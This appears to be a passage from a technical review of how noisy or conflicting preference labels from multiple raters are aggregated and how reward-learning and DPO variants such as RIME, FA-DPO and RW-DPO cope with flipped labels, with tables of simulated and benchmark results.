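### The same error rate, spread differently over the pairs

How well a majority vote works depends on the pattern of the raters' errors as well as their error rate. The table shows how often the majority is wrong under four patterns when every rater errs on 25% of pairs.

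| Where the errors fall | 5 raters | 15 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every pair | 10.4% | 1.7% | Almost 0% |
| 5% error on the easy half of the pairs, 45% on the hard half | 20.4% | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| All raters wrong on the same 6.6% of pairs, independent errors on 19.7% of the rest | 11.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| All raters wrong on the same 25% of pairs | 25% | 25% | 25% |

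The majority vote of five raters is almost never wrong on easy pairs but is wrong on 41% of hard pairs, and the average of the two error rates is 20.4%. Adding raters lowers the error only slowly, because each rater is just slightly better than chance on hard pairs. If all raters err on the same pairs, adding more doesn't help at all.

The easy-and-hard crowd and the crowd with a 6.6% blind spot have the same error rate and the same correlation between two raters' errors, 0.21. With five raters, however, the blind-spot crowd's majority vote has an error rate almost 9 points lower. The difference shrinks to about one point with 101 raters. With 201, the easy-and-hard crowd's majority has the lower error rate (about 4% against 6.6%), because a large enough crowd can overcome difficulty but not a blind spot that all its raters share.

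Correlations of this size occur in practice. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. They calculate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues also found that the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group, so the correlation alone is not enough to choose a method.

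Difficulty also affects how reliable a split vote is. When errors are equally likely on every pair, a three-to-two majority of these five raters is right 75% of the time. In the easy-and-hard crowd it is right only 56% of the time, because close votes mostly come from hard pairs. A method that assumes equal error rates and passes confidence scores to the learner would overstate them.

### Why logistic raters break SML's independence assumption

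SML assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Logistic raters violate this assumption even if the program draws their errors separately, because all of them are close to guessing when the reward gap is small. An error by one rater therefore suggests a small gap, which makes errors by the others more likely.

If each option is better on half the pairs, the covariance between two raters' labels is

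(2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1) + 4 × (covariance of their error probabilities across pairs)

where a₁ and a₂ are the raters' accuracies. SML's derivation contains only the first term. For two raters from the easy-and-hard crowd, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.16. SML would treat the total of 0.41 as a product of two equal accuracies and estimate 82% for each rater instead of 75%.

The same overestimate for everyone would leave the weights unchanged, but logistic raters differ in how much their accuracy depends on the gap. Take two raters from the earlier table, one sharp but careless (beta = 10, epsilon = 0.15) and one careful but poor at seeing small differences (beta = 0.5, epsilon = 0.02). If half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 10, the sharp rater errs on 15% of pairs and the careful one on 20%. In a crowd of two sharp raters and three careful ones, SML gives each careful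 rater slightly more weight than each sharp one, because the careful raters' accuracies rise and fall together with the gap. Weights based on accuracy would give each careful rater about 15% less than each sharp one.

The wrong ranking doesn't affect the labels in this crowd. The weights are so similar that SML reproduces the majority vote, which is wrong on 7.2% of pairs. The correct SML weights would also reproduce it. A method given each pair's gap would be wrong on 5.4%, because it could rely on the sharp raters for close pairs and the careful ones for pairs with wide gaps.

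*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves the general result that majority voting performs worse than the best aggregation rule when raters share hidden factors, such as item difficulty, or tend strongly to agree with one another.

An older method called GLAD, published by Whitehill and others in 2009, does model difficulty. It gives each rater an ability and each item an easiness, and sets the probability of a correct label to

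1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

GLAD uses the logistic choice model, with ability in place of beta and easiness in place of the reward gap, so it fits a crowd of purely logistic raters better than SML or Dawid–Skene does. Chhan and colleagues didn't include GLAD in their comparison. Their result shows that SML usually beats a plain vote when difficulty is shared, but not that SML is the best choice for such crowds.

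### Raters who share a source of error

Raters can also make the same mistakes because they share a habit. SML is vulnerable to this because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose six of 15 raters always choose the longer answer, which is the worse one on 40% of pairs, and the other nine err independently on 15% of pairs. The average error rate is again 25%. The six always agree with one another, so SML gives each of them more than twice the weight of an accurate rater. Together they outweigh the other nine on every pair, so SML's error rate is 40%. A majority vote of all 15 raters is wrong on 16% of pairs, and a majority vote of the nine accurate raters alone would be wrong on 0.6%.

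With four such raters instead of six, the accurate raters still determine the result, although SML gives each of the four about two thirds the weight of an accurate rater. Chhan and colleagues cite a proof by Parisi and colleagues that SML withstands a cartel, a small group that tries to steer the result. A simulation has to vary the cartel's size to find how large it must be before SML fails.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) extended SML to handle groups of dependent raters. Its model adds a layer of hidden sources between the true answer and the raters, and raters who depend on the same source can make the same mistakes. The method, L-SML, uses covariances to look for the groups, estimates each group's source, and then combines the estimates. In a simulation with 20 raters and 10,000 items, it did about as well as the best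 possible rule when up to six raters belonged to one dependent group. When the group was larger, L-SML often failed to identify it, and accuracy fell.

Jaffe and colleagues also tested it on three data sets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, where the raters were about a hundred programs that different laboratories wrote. The table gives error rates averaged over the two possible true answers.

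| Method | Data set S1 | Data set S2 | Data set S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| SML followed by EM | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Weighted vote with exact accuracies, assuming independence | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| L-SML | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

SML followed by EM did as well as a vote that used the programs' exact accuracies. Better estimates of accuracy could not have improved the result, so the remaining loss came from the assumption of independent errors. On S2, the best single program outperformed every combination.

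*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same problem in panels of language models, where the best judge outperformed the panel and established aggregation methods could not close the gap. But in Crowd-PrefRL, SML beat the best rater in nearly every crowd. The simulated raters shared no bias except mild short-sightedness, so the experiment left out the kind of error that makes a crowd worse than its best member.

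### Which method wins in which simulation

In their paper on *Peerannot*, a software library for crowdsourced labels, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024) simulated several kinds of crowd and ran the same aggregation methods on each. Raters sorted items into five categories, whereas a pairwise comparison has two options. Each item received about ten labels, except in the condition with uneven numbers of votes.

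| Simulated crowd | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene with clusters of raters | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater has a random confusion matrix | 77.5% | **89.0%** | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| The same, with uneven numbers of votes per item | 83.0% | **89.5%** | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 24 students copy the confusion matrices of 6 teachers | 71.0% | 75.5% | **81.5%** | 64.5% |
| Half the items easy, half hard | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.0% | **84.5%** |

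The figures are shares of correct labels, and the clustering column gives the result for the best number of clusters that Lefort and colleagues tried. In each condition, the most accurate method makes assumptions that resemble the process that generated the labels. Dawid–Skene is most accurate when every rater has a separate confusion matrix, and GLAD is most accurate when items differ in difficulty. Clustering does best in the teacher-and-student crowd and worst, below the majority vote, when items differ in difficulty.

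In the teacher-and-student condition, which Lefort and colleagues call "correlated mistakes", students share their teacher's error rates but answer independently. They therefore don't make the same mistakes on the same items more often than those rates imply, so the independence assumption holds and Dawid–Skene's model is still correct. Clustering performs better because it estimates 10 matrices instead of 30, which helps when each rater has labelled only about 67 items. The condition doesn't test how the methods handle raters with a common blind spot.

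The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Three of the four simulations use 200 items, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points, and the paper does not report how much results vary between repeated simulations. The fourth uses 500 items, some easy and some hard. Every rater got the easy items right, so all the errors were on the hard items, where majority vote was right about 62% of the time and GLAD about 69%.

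#### Human labels

Simulations favour the method that shares their assumptions, so results on labels from people are an important check. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) fitted six models to four language data sets and compared the inferred labels with labels from experts. On two small data sets with skilled raters, the models did no better than a majority vote. On a third, in which 164 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote was right on 90% of items and Dawid–Skene on 92%.

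That third data set can also be used to test whether modelling shared difficulty helps. A model with an ability for each rater and a difficulty for each item was right on 93% of items. A version of Dawid–Skene that treats the raters as a sample from one population and ignores difficulty also reached 93%. A model with difficulty but no differences between raters reached 89%, slightly below the majority vote. On these data, modelling differences between raters improved accuracy, but modelling difficulty as well did not measurably help. Each item had ten labels, more than in most preference data sets.

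The fourth data set came from an online game in which a few skilled players gave most of the labels and many weaker players gave the rest. Dawid–Skene was right on 94% of items, the version that assumes one population of players on 89%, and the majority vote on 88%. Paun and colleagues attribute the one-population version's lower accuracy to the two distinct groups of players. The shape of the ability distribution in a simulated crowd can therefore matter as well as its average and spread, since a single bell curve would have favoured the one-population version, which did poorly here. The data were too sparse for any of the models that include item difficulty.

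More accurate labels do not always produce a better system. On LabelMe, a set of photographs with one to three human labels each, Lefort and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels best. But a neural network trained on Dawid–Skene's labels classified 81.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained on majority-vote labels and 87.5% when trained on GLAD's. Chhan and colleagues found that better labels did produce better agents, but with only two crowds.

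### Few labels per pair

SML estimates the covariance between two raters' labels from the pairs that both have labelled. If all 15 raters label each of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that covariance is 0.03. If three randomly chosen raters label each pair instead, any two raters share only about 29 pairs, and the standard error rises to 0.19. Two independent raters with 25% error have a covariance of 0.25, and two with 40% error have 0.04, so the estimates would barely distinguish the two cases.

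*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriTrust-PBRL, a method that does not need repeated labels. Each rater can label a separate set of pairs, and a neural network learns one reward from all the labels. The method is the logistic version of the heterogeneous Thurstone model, with the network in place of a fixed list of scores and a trust value in place of each rater's accuracy factor. If a rater's trust value is negative, the method treats that rater's labels as reversed.

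As with Crowd-BT, the labels alone don't determine whether the learned reward points in the right direction or the opposite one. Hosseini and colleagues start with a learned reward of zero and equal influence for every rater, so the larger group sets the direction. In simulations where reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. On four robot tasks with hostile raters, it did better than PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that weights all labels equally, and better than two methods that handle doubtful labels without using the rater's identity. If hostile raters outnumbered reliable ones, the method would tend to learn the opposite of the true reward.

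### A crowd with a hostile trainer

Erskine and colleagues tested their four trainers, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, on several tasks. The agents also received the task's own reward. In the Pac-Man game, the area under the learning curve rose from 547 without feedback to 632 with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and to 661 with feedback on the actions the agent was most uncertain about. In a taxi game, the gain was small, from 201 without feedback to 209 with feedback on random actions and 210 with feedback on uncertain ones. In a simulation of insulin treatment, an adult patient's blood sugar stayed in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones.

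These results show that an agent can benefit from a crowd with a hostile member when it estimates each trainer's reliability. They don't show how much the estimation contributed, because no run combined the same feedback in another way. Its contribution could be large. If each of the four trainers gives one verdict and ties are broken at random, an unweighted vote is wrong 26% of the time, while a vote with ideal weights, which reverses the hostile trainer's verdict, is wrong 9% of the time. This 17-point gap is much larger than the gap of 0 to 4 points in Crowd-PrefRL, where no rater is hostile.

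### Crowds for testing an aggregation method

A claim that one aggregation method is better than another needs to be tested on at least six kinds of crowd. The table describes one version of each, all with 15 raters and an average error rate of 25%. The majority vote's results therefore differ only because of how the errors are distributed and how many raters label each pair.

| Crowd | How to build it | Majority vote's error |
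|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Every rater reverses 25% of labels at random | 1.7% |
| Wide spread | Five raters reverse 5% of labels, ten reverse 35% | 1.1% |
| Shared difficulty | Every rater errs on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones, in equal numbers | 17.3% |
| Shared bias | Six raters follow one habit that is wrong on 40% of pairs, nine err independently on 15% | 16.0% |
| Few labels per pair | Equal rates, but only three raters label each pair | 15.6% |
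| Minority with another reward | Eleven raters err on 15.9% of pairs, four follow a reward that contradicts the majority's on half the pairs | 4.2% |

When all raters have the same error rate, no method can beat the majority vote, and a method that estimates reliability may do worse because its estimates are noisy. When error rates vary widely, weighting can gain at most 1.1 points in a crowd of 15, so the test should also include smaller crowds. It should also include a few excellent raters, like the five in the table. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) derives a corrected version of SML for such crowds.

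The comparison on the crowd with shared difficulty should include GLAD or a similar method. The number of raters who share a bias should vary, since SML tolerates four biased raters but reproduces their bias when there are six. When labels are scarce, the comparison should include methods that learn scores across pairs, such as Crowd-BT or TriTrust-PBRL, and should give every method the same total number of labels.

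For the crowd with a minority, each method needs two scores, one against the majority's reward and one against the minority's. A method that discards the four dissenting raters would improve on the majority vote's 4.2% when scored against the majority's reward, but its labels would still contradict the minority's reward on about half the pairs.

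## How the type of error changes the ranking of learning algorithms

Even the best aggregation method leaves some wrong labels, and aggregation is impossible in the many data sets that have only one label per pair. The learning algorithm then has to handle the errors. Some algorithms are designed to detect wrong labels or allow for them, and which algorithm does best depends partly on which pairs are mislabeled.

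### Two algorithms and six raters

In B-Pref, an early systematic comparison from 2021, Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on labels from each of their six simulated raters, with ten runs per configuration. PrefPPO is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that learns only from the policy's latest behaviour. PEBBLE stores past behaviour and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. It also lets the agent explore before any labels arrive, so that the first clips are varied.

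Both algorithms performed much worse when raters gave wrong labels, even if only one label in ten was flipped. But on Quadruped-walk, raters who skipped pairs of poor clips or marked close pairs as equal were more useful than the oracle. A plausible reason is that the oracle names a winner even when two clips are about equally bad, so the learner is trained on a difference that hardly matters.

B-Pref's raters differ in both the type and the frequency of their errors. The Mistake rater is wrong on 10% of pairs, while the Stoc rater's error rate depends on the task and the stage of training. To test whether the type of error matters in itself, an experimenter has to keep the error rate fixed and change which pairs the rater gets wrong.

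### Filtering out suspect labels

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a filter to PEBBLE. They designed it for the Mistake rater, which had harmed performance the most, because they expected a method that handles the hardest case to adapt easily to milder ones.

RIME relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label should therefore look like an exception. The loss on a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives it. Suppose the model fits the correct labels so well that their loss never exceeds some value rho. It then gives every correct label a probability of at least exp(−rho), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−rho) for a wrong one. The loss on a wrong label is at least

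−ln(1 − exp(−rho)) ≈ −ln(rho) + rho / 2

If rho is 0.1, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.1 and wrong labels a loss of at least 2.35, so a cut-off between the two separates them perfectly.

In practice, RIME sets rho to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in its last update. It raises the cut-off to allow for the spread of the losses, because new behaviour can give correct labels a high loss too. This allowance shrinks during training. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below the cut-off, reverses those above a second, higher cut-off, and drops those in between.

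A bad reward model at the start would make the filter discard the wrong labels and keep making that mistake. RIME therefore trains the reward model before any labels arrive to predict the bonus that PEBBLE's agent receives for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent can then keep everything it learned while exploring, whereas PEBBLE discards its estimates of future reward and performs worse for a while after it switches from exploring to training on the learned reward.

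Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran both algorithms five times per setting on labels with uniform noise. The table gives their average final returns. The maximum return on the first three tasks is 1,000.

| Task | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 848 | 864 | 363 | 535 |
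| Cheetah-run | 652 | 635 | 473 | 466 |
| Quadruped-walk | 575 | 268 | 313 | 130 |
| Sweep Into | 3,467 | 850 | 1,718 | 115 |
| Hammer | 4,058 | 2,478 | 2,391 | 437 |
| Button Press | 3,806 | 2,216 | 2,782 | 259 |

RIME did far better on the four-legged robot and the three robot-arm tasks. It had no clear advantage on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, even though it was built for uniform noise.

### Errors that depend on the clips

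Li and colleagues started from an oracle's labels and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them. At each of these error rates, they varied the noise function that determined which pairs were mislabeled.

Similarity noise is more likely to flip a preference label when the two clips are more alike. One version measures the distance between the clips' raw states and actions. Another first compresses each clip with a neural network, then measures the distance between the results.

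Magnitude noise is meant to flip labels on pairs of clips that differ greatly in some physical quantity. For the walking and running robots, this quantity is the torque on the joints, since violent movements may make a clip look unstable and mislead the viewer. The published formula gives a flip probability of 2/3 when the first clip's average torque is 1 higher than the second's, and 1/3 when it is 1 lower. On randomly ordered pairs, the formula would flip half of all labels, so the experiments must have used another step to reach their rates of 10% to 40%.

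Margin noise reverses the labels of the pairs for which the learner's own reward model predicts the most similar returns. A logistic rater still labels close pairs correctly about half the time, but margin noise makes every selected label wrong. The selection also depends on the learner's current reward model, which no human rater can see. Margin noise is therefore closer to a stress test than to a model of a person. Two algorithms trained under it also get different wrong labels, because their reward models differ.

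Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted sum of the margin score and one of the other scores. For the mixture of magnitude and margin, Li and colleagues tried several weights and report an "optimum" for each task and noise level, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If "optimum" means the most damaging weight, this noise is difficult partly because they searched for the weight that made it so.

The table gives RIME's average final returns under each kind of noise.

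| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similarity, raw | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similarity, compressed | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Raw similarity and margin | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
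| Compressed similarity and margin | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Magnitude and margin | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |

On Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, RIME did worse under every structured noise in the table than under uniform noise. On Walker-walk at 30%, it did better under five of the seven structured noises than under uniform noise. Over all four noise rates, structured noise gave RIME a lower return than uniform noise in 58 of 84 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because all seven structured noises at a given task and rate are compared with the same five uniform-noise runs. On Quadruped-walk at 10%, those five runs had an average return of 575 and a standard deviation of 270, so one lucky run could have changed the outcome of several comparisons.

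PEBBLE, which has no filter, also did worse under structured noise than under uniform noise, but only in 48 of 84 comparisons. The mixture of magnitude and margin harmed it in 11 of 12 comparisons. Structured errors thus seem somewhat harder for any learner, and harder still for one that relies on detecting them.

#### How the ranking changes

The comparison also included two more algorithms without a filter. SURF trains its reward model partly on labels the model itself predicts, and RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour whose reward is uncertain. The table shows some of the largest changes in the ranking of the four algorithms.

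| Task and noise | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 40% uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Cheetah, 40% margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Cheetah, 40% raw similarity and margin | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Walker, 30% uniform | 363 | 535 | 406 | 93 |
| Walker, 30% magnitude | 625 | 209 | 379 | 228 |
| Walker, 30% compressed similarity | 663 | 196 | 447 | 53 |

RIME went from first to last on Cheetah-run when the same share of errors moved to pairs that its reward model scored as close. On Walker-walk, it went from third to first when the errors moved to pairs with large differences in torque. Two papers that tested the four algorithms under different types of this noise would recommend different algorithms.

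Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in the majority of settings. They report that RIME was "not consistently the best" in 94% of cases on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. Their tables of final returns support a weaker claim. Across the 32 settings per task, including those with uniform noise, RIME had the highest average in 6 on Cheetah-run, 16 on Walker-walk and 23 on Quadruped-walk. If the four algorithms were equally good, each would come first in about 8.

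RIME's average was higher than PEBBLE's in 54 of the 84 settings with structured noise, including 24 of 28 on Quadruped-walk but only 10 of 28 on Cheetah-run. The evidence therefore shows that a filter's benefit depends heavily on the task and the noise, and that filtering does harm on some tasks.

#### Why a filter misses structured errors

A filter such as RIME can reject a label only if the reward model gives it a low probability, which means below 9.5% with the loss cut-off of 2.35 in the example above. Margin noise reverses labels on pairs for which the model gives each option close to 50%. The loss on such a label is about 0.69 whether it is right or wrong, so the filter keeps it. Training on these labels changes which pairs the model scores as close, and therefore which labels are reversed in the next round.

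Errors that depend on features also weaken the premise that networks learn wrong labels last. Uniform errors fit no pattern, so the network can only memorise them. If a rater regularly prefers the worse of two clips when they look alike in a certain way, the network can learn that habit, and the correct labels may then look like the exceptions.

Li and colleagues also designed noise to target RIME, by reversing the labels whose wrong version had the highest probability under the reward model. Generating this noise requires the true labels, so no rater could produce it by accident. It generally did more harm than uniform noise, but on Walker-walk RIME scored higher with it at every noise rate (822 against 633 at 20%, for example). Which errors a filter handles badly evidently depends on more than the size of the loss.

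#### Structured noise that was easier

On Walker-walk, similarity noise on raw recordings did less harm than uniform noise at high rates. With 40% wrong labels, RIME reached 360 under similarity noise and 120 under uniform noise. Similar clips tend to earn similar rewards, so an error on such a pair may mislead the reward model only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because with 30% or 40% wrong labels, RIME did worse under similarity noise than under uniform noise on Cheetah-run, Quadruped-walk, Hammer and Button Press.

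RIME did better under magnitude noise than under uniform noise on several tasks. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, it scored 2,907 under magnitude noise, which depended on how far the robot's hand moved, and 1,238 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME learns to recognise the affected pairs by their unusual features, and that a higher noise rate gives it more examples to learn from. PEBBLE's returns fit this explanation, since it lacks RIME's filter and scored about the same under magnitude noise (252) as under uniform noise (237).

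Knowing where errors occur helps a great deal. In an additional test on Walker-walk with similarity noise, Li and colleagues removed the most similar pairs from the training data or reduced their weight. When they knew the share of wrong labels and dropped that share of pairs, starting with the most similar, the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. Even training on only the least similar half of the pairs helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. A developer working with human raters would first have to find out which pairs they tend to mislabel.

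#### A language model as the rater

The last type of noise comes from a model's own mistakes, without a programmed error rule. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that reads images and text, to say which of two images was closer to the goal. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the smallest model chose wrongly on 46% of pairs, mostly when the pole leaned at similar angles in both images. An agent trained on its labels scored −201 (closer to zero is better), while one trained on labels with uniformly random errors at the same rate scored −2,237.

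The comparison went the other way for the larger models, which had only one run each. The middle model got 7% of pairs wrong, and its agent reached −158, against −22 with uniform noise at that rate. In a second task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the models got 30% to 46% of pairs wrong, and no agent solved the task with either kind of noise. These results are too few to show that language-model errors generally resemble similarity noise, although the wrong answers that Li and colleagues display involve similar images or a detail that is hard to see.

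### Allowing for flips in language-model training

When developers train a language model with DPO, they usually have a fixed set of pairs with one label each. Several methods change the DPO loss so that wrong labels do less harm.

The simplest ones assume a single flip probability, epsilon, for all pairs. In rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, the loss on each pair combines the loss L on the label as given with the loss L′ on the reversed label:

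corrected loss = ((1 − epsilon) × L − epsilon × L′) / (1 − 2 × epsilon)

With epsilon = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 × L − 0.33 × L′, where L is the loss on the label received and L′ is the loss on the opposite label. A correct label arrives unchanged 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time. Averaged over both cases, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label, so in expectation the learner trains as if the labels were clean.

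An older method, cDPO, uses label smoothing instead. It trains on (1 − epsilon) × L + epsilon × L′, which does not undo the effect of the flips on average.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that annotation errors depend on what the annotator is reading. Their method, FA-DPO, gives every pair its own flip probability. The probability of the recorded label follows the same formula as in Crowd-BT, where p is the model's probability for that label before any flip:

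(1 − epsilon) × p + epsilon × (1 − p)

FA-DPO predicts the flip probability epsilon with a logistic regression on features of the two answers. These features include the average and difference of their lengths, how unlikely the text is under the language model, and the difference between the model's implicit rewards for them. The regression is first trained in a warm-up phase using a partly trained language model, and then training alternates between the regression and the language model.

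The methods differ most in how they treat a label to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the model to widen the reward gap in favour of the option labelled as better, with epsilon = 0.2. A negative number means the label narrows the gap.

| Method | Model gives the label 95% | Model gives it 50% | Model gives it 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
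| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| FA-DPO | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

FA-DPO gives the implausible label almost no weight, and would push the model in the opposite direction if it estimated a flip probability above 0.5 for the pair. rDPO's correction adds 0.33 to the push of every label, including labels that contradict the model's current preferences. This is right on average because most labels are correct, but the errors may not cancel in a small data set. The extra push also never fades, so the gaps on pairs with a single label keep growing until training stops.

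#### FA-DPO's test

Xu and colleagues created wrong labels with a program of the same kind as FA-DPO's flip model. The program computes a score from features of each pair and reverses every label whose score is at least 0.8. They adjusted the program until it reversed the desired share of labels. In these tests, they let FA-DPO use only the length features so that its flip model would not match the program exactly.

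With 40% of labels reversed, the small language model Pythia-1B identified the better answer in 98.8% of test pairs from HH_Golden when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 58.6% for DPO and 56.8% for rDPO. HH_Golden has large differences between answers. On UltraFeedback, where the differences are smaller, the results were 70.8% for FA-DPO, 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. FA-DPO had a similar advantage with Llama-3.1-8B when 40% of labels were reversed, at 78.9% compared with 66.6% for the next-best method.

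FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B was higher at 40% reversed labels than at 10% (70.8% against 67.2%). More errors probably made it easier to learn the link between features and flips, which RIME may also have learned under magnitude noise. The experiment shows that a learner can undo errors that follow a simple rule based on visible features, but not how closely real annotators' errors follow such a rule. Xu and colleagues had also removed pairs with nearly equal scores from UltraFeedback before adding the flips, which left fewer close calls to confuse with errors.

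### A separate weight for every label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, a method that uses no features. It gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1, much like a rater's reliability in Crowd-BT but for a single label. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. Because freely chosen weights could fit any data set, RW-DPO penalizes lowering them. The penalty keeps a label's weight at exactly 1 if the model's preference matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so with suitable settings the method can reverse a strongly contradicted label.

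Training starts with plain DPO and then alternates between updating the label weights and updating the model. Reward gaps grow as a model trains, so a fixed cut-off would flag more and more labels. RW-DPO therefore divides the gaps by a robust estimate of their spread. In the language-model runs, it flagged a label if the model contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations. With the settings used in those runs, the weight of a flagged label could not fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO could remove almost all of a label's influence but never reverse it.

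#### Three kinds of simulated flips

Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with other methods on simulated comparisons whose true reward was a weighted sum of features. Random label flips are equally likely on every pair. Feature-dependent flips concentrate on pairs with a high value of a feature that doesn't affect the true preference. Clear-cut flips occur only on pairs with a true reward gap of at least 3.5, where a careful logistic rater would err at most 3% of the time.

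The other methods are common ways to deal with errors. The Copas method, published in 1988, uses the same flip model as FA-DPO but with one epsilon for all pairs. Trimmed regression discards the labels that fit worst. The mean-shift method lets individual pairs depart from the model, with a penalty for doing so. PLC-DPO, which Cho and others introduced in 2026, estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

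Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true feature weights, divided by the length of the true weight vector. The first two columns are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, and the clear-cut columns are averages over flip rates of 5% and 10%.

| Method | Random: relative error | Feature-dependent: relative error | Clear-cut: flips flagged | Clear-cut: correct labels flagged | Clear-cut: error in direction |
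|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | none | none | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.556 | none | none | 8.4° |
| Copas | 0.385 | 0.530 | none | none | 5.3° |
| Trimmed regression | 0.410 | 0.560 | 94% | 0.4% | 5.4° |
| Mean-shift | 0.393 | 0.545 | 99% | 34.5% | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 | 99% | 15.1% | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 95% | 0.8% | 5.3° |
| Trained on the unflipped labels | 0.162 | 0.167 | none | none | 4.5° |

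RW-DPO has the lowest error in every error column, but Copas comes very close. On identical simulated data, their relative errors differed by an average of 0.004, about five times the standard error of that difference. The difference is real in these simulations but too small to matter much. The large differences are between plain DPO and all the other methods under random flips, and between careful and careless flagging under clear-cut flips.

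Random flips did not change the direction of the estimated weights on average, but they made all the gaps look smaller than they were. rDPO corrects the scale, so its relative error was much lower than DPO's, although both were about 22 degrees off in direction. When features were skewed, feature-dependent flips also biased the direction in favour of one feature, which a correction based on the overall flip rate cannot repair. DPO and rDPO were then both about 34 degrees off and RW-DPO 32, compared with 9 for a model trained on the unflipped labels.

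The ranking also depends on how many labels are flipped. With no flips, DPO matched the model trained on unflipped labels, at 0.162, and RW-DPO was at 0.178. rDPO was at 0.445 and trimmed regression at 0.722. With 10% random flips, Copas was best, at 0.212 compared with 0.227 for RW-DPO. With 40% feature-dependent flips, rDPO had the lowest relative error, but no method came near the correct direction.

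Luo and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a fifth of the comparisons, using clean labels that a developer would not have. Tuning on noisy labels could change the ranking again, especially for methods that depend on a well-placed cut-off.

#### Fine-tuning with random flips

The language-model test used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels reversed at random. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on unaltered labels, as judged by a separate reward model. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good. The figures are averages over three runs. rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate.

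| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

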